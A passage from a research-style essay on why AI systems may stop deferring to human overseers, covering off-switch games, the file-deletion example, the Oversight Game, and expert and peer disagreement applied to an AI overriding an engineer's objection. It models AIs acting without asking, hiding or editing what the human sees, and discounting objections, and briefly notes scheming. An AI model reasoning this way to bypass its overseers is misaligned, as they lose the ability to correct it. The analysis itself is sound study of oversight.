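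If the robot's doubt is the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the last row applies. The competing explanations fit all of Tom's behaviour, including his objection, because he would object to losing the coffee whether he loved it or had a craving. The robot therefore remains 60 per cent sure that he has cravings and throws the coffee away. If it had started out only 30 per cent sure, throwing it away would have been worth −0.5, and the robot would have left the coffee alone whether or not he objected.

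A more cautious robot might try to limit the damage in case it was wrong, but this is difficult if it knows nothing about how a person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever such a robot does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Moral doubt doesn't always support deference either. Suppose an AI can't decide whether it is wrong to farm insects. Asking its overseer helps only if her view is evidence about the answer, and following her view over its own makes sense only if she is the better judge. And if the AI asks Bob which of his preferences should count, his answer may depend on whether the AI has already converted him.

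### Making an AI more uncertain on purpose

If an AI's uncertainty won't last on its own, its designers could try to add more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer building a robot for customers she hasn't met. Each customer gives the robot a rough estimate of how much an action would be worth to them. The designer can program the robot to treat these estimates as less reliable than they are, which leaves it more uncertain and more inclined to wait for the customer's decision.

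The robots became less useful when they were more uncertain than the evidence justified. Giving a robot the same incentive to wait reduced its value more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

A customer's veto protects her from a robot's bad proposals, but it doesn't help the robot find a good one. Suppose one action is worth 10 to her, and she will veto any other, with the robot then earning nothing. What she says identifies the right action 80 per cent of the time. A robot that acts on what she says earns 8 on average, however many actions there are. A robot that ignores her and guesses earns an average of 5 if there are two actions, but only 1 if there are ten.

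Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that giving an AI incentives to accept oversight will probably get harder as its decisions become more complex. People will trust the most capable systems with complex decisions, so making an AI more uncertain about human preferences would reduce its usefulness most in the cases where overseers most need that uncertainty.

A capable AI might also notice that its doubt is unjustified. If its designer told it that customers' estimates were right 60 per cent of the time, but it found that they were right 80 per cent, it would have good evidence that the designer's figure was wrong. To stop the AI from correcting it, the designer would have to build in a mistake that learning could not remove. Even then, the added doubt would make the AI defer only on questions that the customer's decision could help answer.

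### Schwitzgebel's humble superintelligence

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more hopeful in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026). He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligent AI has a significant chance of causing human extinction, but thinks people could reduce the risk by designing it to be humble, cautious and "multilateral", meaning it seeks people's support before it acts.

His model of humility is a professor teaching Kant. She knows far more than her students and could out-argue any of them, but she accepts that one of them might be right about a passage she has misread. She can keep this attitude by imagining an equally expert philosopher who disagrees with her. A superintelligent AI could similarly imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it.

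This shows that someone can be humble among people who know less than she does. But this kind of humility gives her a reason to listen, which is weaker than a reason to defer. If the professor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the student is right, she should reread the passage, then teach her own interpretation if she still disagrees. Imagining a critic who is also an expert makes her less sure of herself, but it doesn't make the student any more reliable. Similarly, an AI that imagined a rival superintelligence might want to consult the rival.

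Schwitzgebel's case for caution is stronger, because it doesn't depend on other people knowing better. If anyone who thinks a plan is good can carry it out alone, the plan goes ahead even when 99 per cent of those involved think it is bad. If 100 AI systems can each carry out a harmful plan, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63 per cent. If a majority had to agree, the chance would be practically zero. Even a very reliable AI therefore has a reason to wait for agreement.

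Schwitzgebel adds that a superintelligent AI often couldn't foresee the results of its actions in a world with others like it. To predict what another AI would do, it might have to carry out all of that AI's reasoning, and the other AI might be trying to predict it at the same time. Greater intelligence wouldn't remove this uncertainty, since the other AIs could be just as intelligent. He compares the resulting caution to Edmund Burke's preference for gradual change over revolution.

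These doubts could last, but they give an AI no particular reason to defer to people. The agreement that prevents rash action could come from other AI systems, and a human overseer would be even worse at predicting them. A cautious AI would prefer small, reversible steps, and accepting shutdown is often one of those, but not if the AI is running a city's electrical grid. Schwitzgebel's proposal includes seeking human approval, and he thinks designers could probably instil caution and multilateralism directly. An AI built that way would consult people because its designers made it do so, whether or not its doubts gave it a reason to.

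Schwitzgebel also suggests Daoism as a model. The AI would value human life as a nature lover values wild animals, and would let it take its course. A nature lover is humble about interfering but doesn't ask the animals what they want. A commenter, Jared Harris, objected that such an AI could come to preserve people in a state it found beautiful, whatever they thought about it, or manipulate them without their noticing. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

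### Doubt that comes back

An overseer does better out of doubt that she can resolve but that keeps returning. Preferences that change for reasons unconnected with the AI produce doubt like this. Suppose that on 1 January an AI knows for certain which of two options a person prefers, and that each month there is a 2 per cent chance that she switches. After *n* months without news, the chance that the AI's information is wrong is:

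(1 − 0.96ⁿ) / 2

That is 4 per cent after two months, 6 per cent after three and 19 per cent after a year. If she is wrong about her own preference 5 per cent of the time, the AI does better by letting her decide from the third month onwards. Her answer removes most of the doubt, which then builds up again.

New situations can have the same effect. Tom's heart condition turned a harmless gap in the robot's knowledge into one that mattered, and he was in a good position to fill it. Preferences that people form only when they choose can also have this effect. The couple picking their wedding music couldn't have told the AI their preference in advance, because they hadn't formed one yet.

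How often an AI needs to ask still depends on its competence. If it could detect nine out of ten changes in the person's preferences from other evidence, its chance of missing a change in any given month would be 0.2 per cent, and her decision would not become more reliable than the AI's for more than two years. An AI that could predict which song the couple would settle on would not need to let them listen to both to make an accurate choice.

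## When the AI sees what the human cannot

Even an AI that knew exactly what a person wanted could have a reason to bypass her, because the right decision also depends on facts she may not know. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot never knows a relevant fact that the human doesn't. Real AI systems often do, as when a coding agent has read every file in a program whose owner has read none of them. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) changed the game to allow for this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, and found that an AI may then avoid shutdown even if it shares the human's goal completely and the human reasons perfectly.

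This version starts with a random state S, which includes everything relevant to the decision. The human and the AI each observe something about S, though possibly not all of it. The AI then has its usual three options: act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. Both players receive a payoff of u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't.

A policy specifies what a player does after each possible observation. Garber and colleagues look for optimal policy pairs, in which the human's policy and the AI's policy together give the highest expected payoff. They assume that the game lasts one round and has finitely many states and observations, that asking carries no penalty, and that both players know the rules and the payoffs. These conditions should favour deference because they remove the human errors and the penalty for asking that made earlier robots stop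 deferring.

### The file deletion game

Suppose Maya wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability. She knows which, but the AI doesn't. The AI has a piece of code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on 2.0. The AI knows which kind it is, but Maya doesn't. These are the payoffs for running the code:

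| Maya's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code merely fails on version 2.0. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the AI always asks, Maya has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she says yes. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

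But when the code is legacy, both of her answers are wrong. She blocks it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and allows it on 2.0, where it fails. The AI can work this out, so it compares its options as follows:

| What the AI sees | Run the code at once | Ask Maya | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy code | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Modern code | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The AI therefore runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

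Maya reasons correctly about whether to run the code, given that she can't tell what kind it is. The AI can tell, and her answer is wrong whenever the code is legacy.

The human and the AI both know the payoff table, so the AI has nothing left to learn about what she wants, and its advantage over her doesn't come from knowing her preferences. It also doesn't know more than she does overall, since only she knows the version. A gap in information can therefore end deference even when the AI's knowledge of people's preferences plays no part.

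### When one side knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues call a player's observation redundant if it adds no information about the state beyond what the other player has observed. They prove that if the AI's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always waits (Proposition 4.3). The original off-switch game is one such case. The human doesn't need to know everything about the state, only whatever the AI knows about it. If the human's observations are redundant instead, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI never waits.

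The proposition guarantees only that such a pair exists, and other pairs may do equally well. Suppose the AI knew Maya's version as well as the code type. It could act alone, or it could switch itself off whenever the code would fail and ask her whenever it would work, with Maya approving every request. Both options would give the same payoff. In the second, she would still have a working off switch, but her approval would make no difference, and if asking reduced the payoff at all, the AI would stop asking.

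### More information, less deference

Between these extremes, one might expect an AI to defer more if people gave the human more information or gave the AI less. Garber and colleagues found counterexamples to both. In the first, Maya's computer has three equally likely versions, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

| Maya's version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
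| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If Maya can see only the first digit of the version, she says yes on 2.0 and no otherwise. The AI does best by always asking, which gives an average payoff of 1.

If Maya can see the whole number, she also says yes on version 1.1, which is right for type B code but wrong for type A. She still says no on 1.0, which is also wrong for type A. Asking her about type A code is now worth a third of a point on average, down from 1, while running it without asking is worth two-thirds. So the AI stops asking about type A, and the average payoff rises to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if it had kept asking every time. Maya gains from knowing more in either case, but she gains more if, half the time, the AI runs the code without asking her.

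In the opposite example, an AI offers to fix a programmer's bugs. For a novice, the AI's help is worth 2, 3 or 4 when there are few, some or many bugs. For an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2, because the AI sometimes adds bugs of its own. The programmer knows her skill and the AI sees the bugs. An AI that can tell all three levels of bugs apart asks when there are few or some, and acts alone when there are many. An AI that can't distinguish some from many asks only when there are few, because otherwise acting alone is worth 2 on average and asking is worth 1.75. Withholding information from an AI, like deliberately making it more uncertain, can make it less useful without making it more deferential.

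Extra information never lowers the payoff if two conditions hold (Theorem 4.7). The players must follow an optimal policy pair, and it must be possible to recreate the poorer observations by adding noise to each player's richer observations separately, though the noise may depend on a shared random signal. This result extends Good's theorem to two players. It doesn't limit how much the AI waits, because new information lets the players run the code in a new combination of cases, and the best combination may need more waiting or less.

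Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also prove that finding an optimal policy pair is NP-hard, so real people and AI systems may not find one. Maya does better on average in these examples when the AI bypasses her, but the researchers warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about.

### Messages between them

In the file deletion game, the AI could solve the problem by telling Maya which kind of code it has. She would then say yes exactly when the code suited her computer. The average payoff would be 2, the highest possible, and the AI would do best by asking every time. But if Maya told the AI which version she has, it could reach the same payoff without asking.

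Garber and colleagues generalise this by adding one round of free messages before anyone acts. If the AI has at least as many distinct messages as possible observations, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always waits. Likewise, if the human has at least as many distinct messages as she has possible observations, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI never waits. More messages, like more information, cannot lower the payoff from optimal play.

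A limited set of messages can have odd effects. In one example the AI may observe any of three things, one of them far more common than the others. If it can't send messages, it does best by always waiting. If it can send two, it can use them to tell the human which of the rare things it has seen, and act alone whenever it sees the common one. It may then hardly ever ask. With three messages it can describe everything and go back to always waiting. (With the payoffs printed in the paper, always waiting does equally well with two messages. Raising one payoff by half makes acting alone strictly better, so the result holds.)

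Messages from the human can have the opposite effect. In another example, the AI waits in 20 per cent of cases when she can't send a message and in 40 per cent when she can send one of two, because it can tell from her message when her decision will be useful. But if she could report everything she saw, the AI would never need to wait.

When the AI asks Maya only about modern code, the request itself reveals what kind of code it has. Garber and colleagues found the same effects of information on deference with a human who ignores this clue and decides from her own observation alone. Letting this human see more can even lower the payoff. In one example it falls from a half to a third, because she becomes warier and blocks an action that the AI would have proposed only when it was safe. An AI that shared her goal would then have a reason to keep her less informed.

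### What the Oversight Game guarantees

Maya makes one decision, and there is no penalty for asking her. The Oversight Game of Overman and Bayati, in which an AI learned to ask for help near lava, covers many decisions and penalizes the use of human attention. The human decides whether to check at the same time as the AI decides whether to ask. If it asks and she checks, she can replace its planned action or shut it down. Overman and Bayati gave her no way to intervene unless the AI asked, because they wanted to know what would make an AI ask voluntarily.

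Their main guarantee is that if the AI does at least as well by acting alone at a point where it used to ask, the human does no worse (Theorem 1). It rests on these assumptions:

- The game is a Markov potential game. This means that there is a single function, Φ, that tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes policy and the other doesn't, the expected total reward of the player who changed moves by exactly as much as Φ.
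- Any part of the human's reward that Φ leaves out does not fall when the AI asks less. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption. It rules out a human who benefits from being asked for its own sake.
- The AI changes what it does in one state only, and the human's policy stays the same.

The proof is short. In a Markov potential game, each player's expected reward V is the sum of Φ and a term U that the player's own policy cannot affect:

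V_AI = Φ + U_AI and V_H = Φ + U_H

When only the AI changes its policy, U_AI stays fixed, so any gain to the AI is a gain in Φ. The human receives the same gain plus the change in U_H, which is not negative under the ask-burden assumption. The result also covers a series of such changes, if none of them makes the AI worse off. It doesn't cover a human who checks less carefully as the AI asks less often.

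The assumptions already supply most of the alignment. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, so that whatever helps the AI helps the human by definition. Overman and Bayati accept this, and treat the assumptions as instructions to designers. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the rewards differ. If each player's reward can depart from a shared one by up to κ (kappa) at every step, the human can lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) sets how much later rewards count. In the lava simulation, γ was 0.99, and the penalty was 0.1 for asking a question and 50 for entering the lava. A departure of just 0.1 would allow a loss of 40. That is a worst case, and in a simulation where the two players' penalties differed, they still learned to avoid the lava completely.

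Overman and Bayati proved more for a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, questions and checks. If at least one pair of policies is completely safe, then a safe pair with the lowest penalty for questions and checks is stable, meaning neither player can lower that penalty alone without risking an unsafe action (Theorem 2). But designers have to list the unsafe actions in advance.

They also trained two language models to play the AI and the human in 144 scenarios involving everyday software. In one, a user asks an assistant to unlock the front door for everyone invited to a party, without saying which email was the invitation or when access should end. After training, the model playing the AI asked at about 99 per cent of risky steps and 4 per cent of safe ones. This is good evidence that two models can learn when to consult each other, but weaker evidence about human oversight, because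 no person took part and a check at a risky step always prevented the violation.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) points out that neither player in this game has private information. Maya's difficulty therefore cannot arise in it. The newer paper proposes a model in which only the human knows her preferences and only the AI knows how good its proposals are likely to be. Even without private information, the guarantee is compatible with what happened to Maya. She and the AI had the same payoffs, so when the AI gained by running legacy code without asking, she gained too. The guarantee protects only her payoff, which can rise even as she loses her say in what the AI does.

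### Whether telling the human more restores deference

When Maya was told the code type, the AI deferred to her because she knew her version and it didn't. Now suppose the AI can look up her version and still tells her the code type. They know the same facts and want the same thing, so they would make the same decision. The average payoff is 2 whether or not the AI asks her, so even a slight delay would be enough reason not to ask.

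Telling the human more therefore restores deference only if she knows something the AI doesn't. If that is a fact, such as her operating system's version, the deference may not last, because a more capable AI with wider access can find more facts for itself. If it is her preferences, telling her everything returns them to the original off-switch game, where whether the AI defers depends on how unsure it still is about what she wants and how often she makes mistakes.

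The AI may also be unable to tell the human everything. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an AI with the same goals as a human never needs to hide anything from her if it can send her unlimited messages. They add that the proof ignores the time and effort messages take, and assumes she can understand and act on them.

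A fallible human may even make better choices with less information. In one example from Emmons and colleagues, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better. They assume that the user is noisily rational, so she errs more when she knows that little is at stake. In the example, she picks the wrong setting about 13 per cent of the time after reading the manual and 2 per cent after reading the summary, so an AI trying to help her would show her the summary.

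It might also edit what she sees. In another of their examples, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Only the AI knows which ones will work with her other software, and it has no way to tell her, so it removes the rest from the list, even if that leaves only one. She then chooses well even if she doesn't know that the AI has changed anything.

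## Deferring to experts and peers in formal epistemology

An AI and a person can want exactly the same thing and still disagree about the facts. Formal epistemologists, who use probability to study belief, ask how much one party's opinion should change the other's. Their answers test the second premise of the erosion argument, that an AI gains by deferring only if its overseer is the better judge or her instruction reveals what people want.

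### Experts and gurus

The simplest rule comes from the logician Haim Gaifman. To treat someone as an expert on a subject is to adopt whatever probabilities she has:

Pr(H | the expert's probability for H is *x*) = *x*

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If you treat her as an expert and learn that she thinks rain is 60 per cent likely, you should think so too.

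Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* distinguishes two reasons to defer to someone. A database expert has more evidence than you, and an analyst expert is better at working out what the evidence supports. A good forecaster is both. If she is drunk, she still has the evidence, but her judgment of it is unreliable.

You may also know something she doesn't. In Elga's example, you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. You shouldn't adopt her figure, but you can still rely on her judgment by adopting the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru. If Q stands for her opinions and X for your extra information:

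Pr(H | her opinions are Q) = Q(H | X)

An AI could keep treating its overseer as a guru long after it had more information than she did. Maya, who had to approve code without knowing what kind it was, reasoned well from what she knew. An AI that trusted her judgment would ask what she would decide if she also knew the kind of code.

This protects an overseer less than it seems to. The AI has to work out what she would think if she knew more, and it can override her actual order on that basis. If she says "stop", it may conclude that she would have said "go" had she known more. She can correct a mistake in that reasoning only if the AI tells her what it knows and waits for her answer.

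Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If your weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that she had gone mad. You might also have trusted the wrong forecaster.

### Total trust

Gaifman's rule leads to a contradiction when an expert is unsure that she is the expert, as a sensible overseer often will be. Suppose you want to defer to whoever is the best judge in the room. That may be Carol, but she is only 80 per cent sure that she is the best judge. If you suppose that she is, the rule requires you to adopt all her opinions, including her 80 per cent confidence. But under that supposition, you must be 100 per cent sure that she is the best judge.

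One repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this rule is too weak. Suppose you think two possibilities are equally likely, and you know that the expert will give 80 per cent to the false one. If she learned that she was the expert, she could work out which possibility was true. You can therefore satisfy the rule even though she would lose every time you let her bet for you.

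Their own proposal is that you defer to someone if, whatever the decision, you would rather she made it for you using her probabilities than make it yourself using your own. They compare this to giving her power of attorney. They prove that it is equivalent to a condition on beliefs called total trust (Theorem 2.2 of their paper). For every quantity X and every number *t*:

E[X | her estimate of X is at least *t*] ≥ *t*

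So if you learn that her estimate of something is at least 10, yours should be at least 10 too, though it doesn't have to match hers. Suppose you are undecided between two possibilities, and you know that she will be 90 per cent sure of the first if it is true and 80 per cent sure of the second if the second is true. Once you learn that she is 90 per cent sure of the first, you can be certain of it. She is less confident than she could be, but she always favours the true possibility, so you would gladly let her decide.

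The condition has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, a bet pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three things is true. You expect to lose 0.26 on it, but the expert is certain to value it at 0.3 or more and accept it. You would defer to her on the probability of any claim, but you shouldn't let her decide whether to take the bet. An AI could similarly trust its overseer's answer to every factual question and still have reason not to let the overseer decide.

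You totally trust someone about a quantity exactly when you expect her estimate to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy (Theorem 3.2). Expecting her to do better on a single popular measure, such as squared error, is not enough.

### Total trust and the off switch

Dorst and colleagues don't discuss off switches, so the link to the off-switch game is an inference. By the formula for the robot's incentive to defer in that game, where U is the action's value to the human, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when:

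E[U | she allows the action] ≥ 0 and E[U | she stops it] ≤ 0

If she decides by her own estimate of U, this is the condition for total trust, applied only to U and the threshold zero. A perfectly rational human knows U, so the robot totally trusts her about it and, as the off-switch theorem states, never does worse by waiting.

Total trust requires the same thing in every possible decision. An AI that totally trusted its overseer would have no reason to disable its off switch, whatever it was planning. As it became more competent, it would lose that trust one subject at a time, starting with those where the overseer's estimates no longer improved on its own.

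But even total trust gives an AI no reason to let its overseer make the final decision if it can hear her opinion first. In an example from the LessWrong post *Local Trust*, you initially think rain is 40 per cent likely. A forecaster knows more than you but is slightly overconfident, so when she says 75 per cent, you think the chance is 70. You would rather bet by her forecasts than by your original 40 per cent, but you would do better still to hear her say 75 and then bet as if the chance were 70.

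An AI that trusts its overseer will therefore prefer her decision to one it makes without hearing from her. But, like Rob with Alice, it loses nothing by hearing from her and then deciding for itself.

### Disagreement between peers

Most advisers aren't experts, but their opinions still deserve some weight. An epistemic peer, for example, is someone as likely as you to be right about the question at hand. Suppose you and a peer watch a horse race, and each of you is confident that a different horse won. On the equal-weight view, which Elga defends, you should think your peer is as likely to be right as you are.

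He argues that favouring your own opinion would lead to an absurd result. Suppose you decided that you were 70 per cent likely to be right whenever you and your friend disagreed. After 100 disagreements, you would be practically certain that you had been right in most of them, and you would conclude that you were the better judge. You would have reached that conclusion just by comparing your friend's answers with your own, without learning who won any of the races.

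This restricts how an AI may come to think itself better than its overseers. It can't count their disagreements with it as their mistakes, so it needs evidence from outside the dispute, such as results that someone else has checked. An AI with such evidence can use it, though, because Elga extends his rule to advisers who are better or worse than you. Under this rule, when someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability that, leaving aside your reasoning about the question itself, you would have given to being right in such a disagreement.

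The circumstances of a disagreement affect how much weight each answer deserves. If you know that your friend reasons poorly in hot weather, you can favour your own answer on a hot day. If two people split a modest restaurant bill and one calculates a share of $28 while the other calculates $280, the first can reasonably think that the second has made a mistake, because answers that look absurd are usually wrong. But if each finds the other's answer absurd, and each has been right about half the time in such cases before, the two answers are equally likely to be right.

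Critics object that the equal-weight view would make people spineless, because intelligent people disagree about almost every interesting question and we would have to suspend judgment on most of them. Elga replies that real disputes are rarely between peers in his sense. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each already has reason to think the other a poor judge of the subject. By the same reasoning, an AI that disagreed with its overseers about many connected questions might not count them as peers on any of those questions.

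The view may also undermine itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes it, so anyone who does should become less confident in it. *More Hope for Conciliationism* reports that philosophers have mostly criticized views on which disagreement should greatly lower your confidence.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, argues that on the equal-weight view, what you should believe depends only on how opinions are distributed, not on what the original evidence supports. Two people who both misread the evidence could then make their beliefs reasonable just by splitting the difference. On his total-evidence view, what you should believe depends on all your evidence, including the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. Someone who has read the original evidence correctly may therefore keep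 more of her confidence than someone who has misread it.

Kelly's view is plausible as an account of what makes a belief reasonable, but it is harder for an overseer to rely on than Elga's rule. An AI that has misread the evidence will usually think it has read it correctly, so it will stay confident when someone needs to correct it. Under Elga's rule, rechecking its own argument gives the AI no reason to discount the overseer's objection. But when the AI is right, the same rule leaves it undecided if a peer mistakenly objects.

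### An objection from a less reliable person

Suppose an AI at a waterworks wants to reprogram the pumps, and Ines, an engineer there, objects. The AI is right about such plans 95 per cent of the time and Ines is right 70 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than when it is right. There are two ways for them to disagree:

- The AI is right and Ines is wrong: 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285
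- The AI is wrong and Ines is right: 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035

By Elga's rule, the AI's confidence in its plan should now be:

0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035) ≈ 0.89

Her objection has lowered the AI's confidence in the plan from 95 to 89 per cent. Whether that is enough to stop it depends on how much it could gain or lose by going ahead. Suppose a good plan gains 1 and a mistake loses 10. Going ahead would have an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 without her objection, but with it the expected value is about −0.2, so the AI stops.

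The AI does so while still thinking that she is probably wrong. It has treated her objection as evidence, and that evidence happened to be strong enough to settle what it does.

The next table keeps Ines and the stakes the same and changes only the AI.

| How often the AI is right | Its confidence after her objection | Value of going ahead | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89.1% | −0.20 | Stops |
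| 96% | 91.1% | 0.03 | Goes ahead |
| 99% | 97.7% | 0.75 | Goes ahead |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.97 | Goes ahead |

An improvement of one percentage point is enough to make the AI ignore her. At 99.9 per cent, her objection hardly affects its confidence.

As in the off-switch game, the AI would heed her objection again if the stakes were higher. The 95 per cent AI acts if she approves and stops if she objects whenever the harm from a mistake is between about 8 and 44 times the benefit of success. For the 99.9 per cent AI, the range is about 430 to 2,300 times. Below its range, each AI acts whatever she says, and above it, neither acts even with her approval. As an AI grows more competent, she therefore has a say only over more dangerous actions.

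More objectors would also help. If all their errors were independent, objections from six engineers as reliable as Ines would make even the 99.9 per cent AI stop at the original stakes, but objections from five would not.

Becoming better at spotting the AI's mistakes would not help Ines much on its own. Suppose she caught every mistake made by the AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but still objected to 30 per cent of its good plans. She would raise about 300 false alarms for every correct objection, so the AI would still go ahead when she objected. Her objections would stop it only if she objected to no more than about one good plan in 100.

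### Shared mistakes

Errors are often not independent. Ines may have learned about the plan from the AI's own summary, or she and the AI may have relied on the same faulty sensor. Elga notes that the number of people who agree matters less if they didn't reach their conclusions independently.

In the table below, the AI is still right 95 per cent of the time and Ines 70 per cent. Only the overlap between their mistakes changes.

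| Share of the AI's mistakes that Ines also makes | The AI's confidence after she objects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.7% | Stops |
| 30% (independent errors) | 89.1% | Stops |
| 50% | 91.7% | Goes ahead |
| 72% | 95.0% | Goes ahead |
| 100% | 100% | Goes ahead |

Once she shares more than about 44 per cent of the AI's mistakes, her objection no longer stops it. At 72 per cent, her objection doesn't change the AI's confidence, and beyond that it makes the AI more confident. If she makes every mistake that the AI makes, she disagrees with it only when she alone is wrong.

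An overseer whose mistakes differ from the AI's is therefore more useful than an equally accurate one who thinks like the AI. The same applies to a group of overseers, so six engineers who have all read the AI's summary may provide little better oversight than one.

### Predictable objections

Ines's objection also gives the AI no new evidence if the AI already knew she would object. If she objects to every change to the pumps, as Tom would object to losing his coffee in any case, the AI stays 95 per cent confident.

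She may instead judge each plan on its merits, while the AI knows her well enough to predict her conclusion. Her judgment is still good evidence, but the AI can use it without asking her. If it predicts that she will object, its confidence falls to 89 per cent and it abandons the plan; otherwise it goes ahead. Asking her has no value because her actual answer would not change what the AI does.

However, the AI has to predict her answer very accurately before asking her adds little. If it can't predict her answer at all, asking adds 0.065 to the average value of its plans. If it predicts correctly nine times in ten, asking still adds 0.058. At 99 times in 100, asking adds only 0.006, which any real delay would probably outweigh.

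In this case, Ines's judgment still influences the AI, but she no longer has any control over it. If the AI's model of her is wrong, or she changes her mind, she has no chance to say so.

### When people should defer to the AI

These rules don't depend on which party is human. Ines is at first 70 per cent sure that the plan is bad. When she learns that the AI disagrees, her confidence should drop to 11 per cent. If wrongly approving a plan is no worse than wrongly blocking one, she should follow the AI's recommendation every time.

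It is less clear what should happen to her own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Joseph Raz's account of authority from action to belief. In *A vallási autoritás modern kori védelme*, an essay on religious authority published in Hungarian, Zagzebski (2023) argues that someone has authority over what I believe if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing that person than by working it out myself. On this account, I should then let that person's view replace my own weighing of the evidence. Zagzebski allows that this may be unwise if the other person is only slightly more reliable, or if several authorities contradict one another.

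*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) considers the same idea for AI systems that judge some subject better than their users. On the view Lange calls AI Preemptionism, the system's output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. The main argument is that if the system's track record shows it is more reliable than the user, mixing in the user's own opinion is likely to make the user less accurate.

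Ines, for example, would be right 95 per cent of the time if she always followed the AI, but only 89 per cent of the time if she trusted herself in a randomly chosen quarter of their disagreements.

Lange rejects AI Preemptionism because he thinks the usual objections to deferring completely to human experts are stronger for AI. A user may assume that a highly successful system has already taken her reasons into account. AI can also shape what she sees and believes, which makes its mistakes harder to notice. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, she gives up her own understanding and gets no explanation to replace it. A doctor, for example, could have a diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan it rests on.

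He proposes that people treat an AI's output as one contribution to their total evidence, though a weighty one. They should defer by default but withhold or reconsider their deference if:

- the question is outside the subject on which someone has validated the AI;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it;
- they have reasons of their own that it plausibly did not consider.

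The stakes at the waterworks support Lange. If Ines let the AI's verdict replace her own, she would never object, and its plans would be worth 0.45 on average. If both treated her judgment as further evidence, the AI would stop when she objected, and the average would rise to 0.515. The track-record argument is right that her opinion would not make the final verdict more accurate. But her objection lowers the chance that the AI's verdict is right from 95 to 89 per cent, and that difference matters when mistakes are so harmful.

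This advantage disappears with the 99.9 per cent AI. If it stopped whenever she objected, the average value of its plans would fall from 0.99 to 0.70. If it combined the evidence properly, it would go ahead despite her objection, which is the same result as replacing her reasons.

Lange says his account gives people a reason, independent of moral or political values, to keep control of AI, because someone has to notice when one of the four conditions applies. It also encourages experts to keep up their skills. Both benefits last only while people can recognise the AI's errors and still know things it has overlooked. In 2025, he thought few AI systems met the standard for default deference, although some medical imaging systems came close.

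Elga's rule doesn't settle how reliable an adviser is. He leaves that question open because he considers it too large and too different from one subject to another. It is hardest to answer when nobody can check the AI's answers, and people may soon have to rely on AI in those cases. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a future in which AI systems do virtually all the work of making their successors safe, managing other risks and choosing strategies. People could begin by deferring on some tasks and keeping others.

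The essay's proposals mostly assume that developers have separately dealt with scheming and with other problems that could make tests misleading. Without that assumption, Ines might learn little from a record of 95 per cent in testing about how the AI would behave in use. The essay recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, partly because more capable ones are more likely to scheme, so people don't always have more reason to trust a more competent AI.

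Redwood Research also wants these systems to remain corrigible to some group of people. The rules for experts and peers can justify people relying on the AI, but they give the AI little reason to accept correction on matters it judges better than people do. Under the essay's proposal, people would also keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how Earth should be governed, where being right about the facts may not be enough.

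## Raz's service conception: when authority over a competent person lapses

Ines can accept that the AI knows more about pumps than she does and still refuse to take orders from it. A directive from someone with practical authority is more than good advice, because the people it covers have a duty to follow it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could justify submitting to another person's will in this way.

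Raz set out the service conception of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised it in a 2006 article. On this view, an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Its legitimacy therefore depends on how competent it is compared with the person it directs, because someone who would do better alone doesn't need its help.

### The expert pharmacologist

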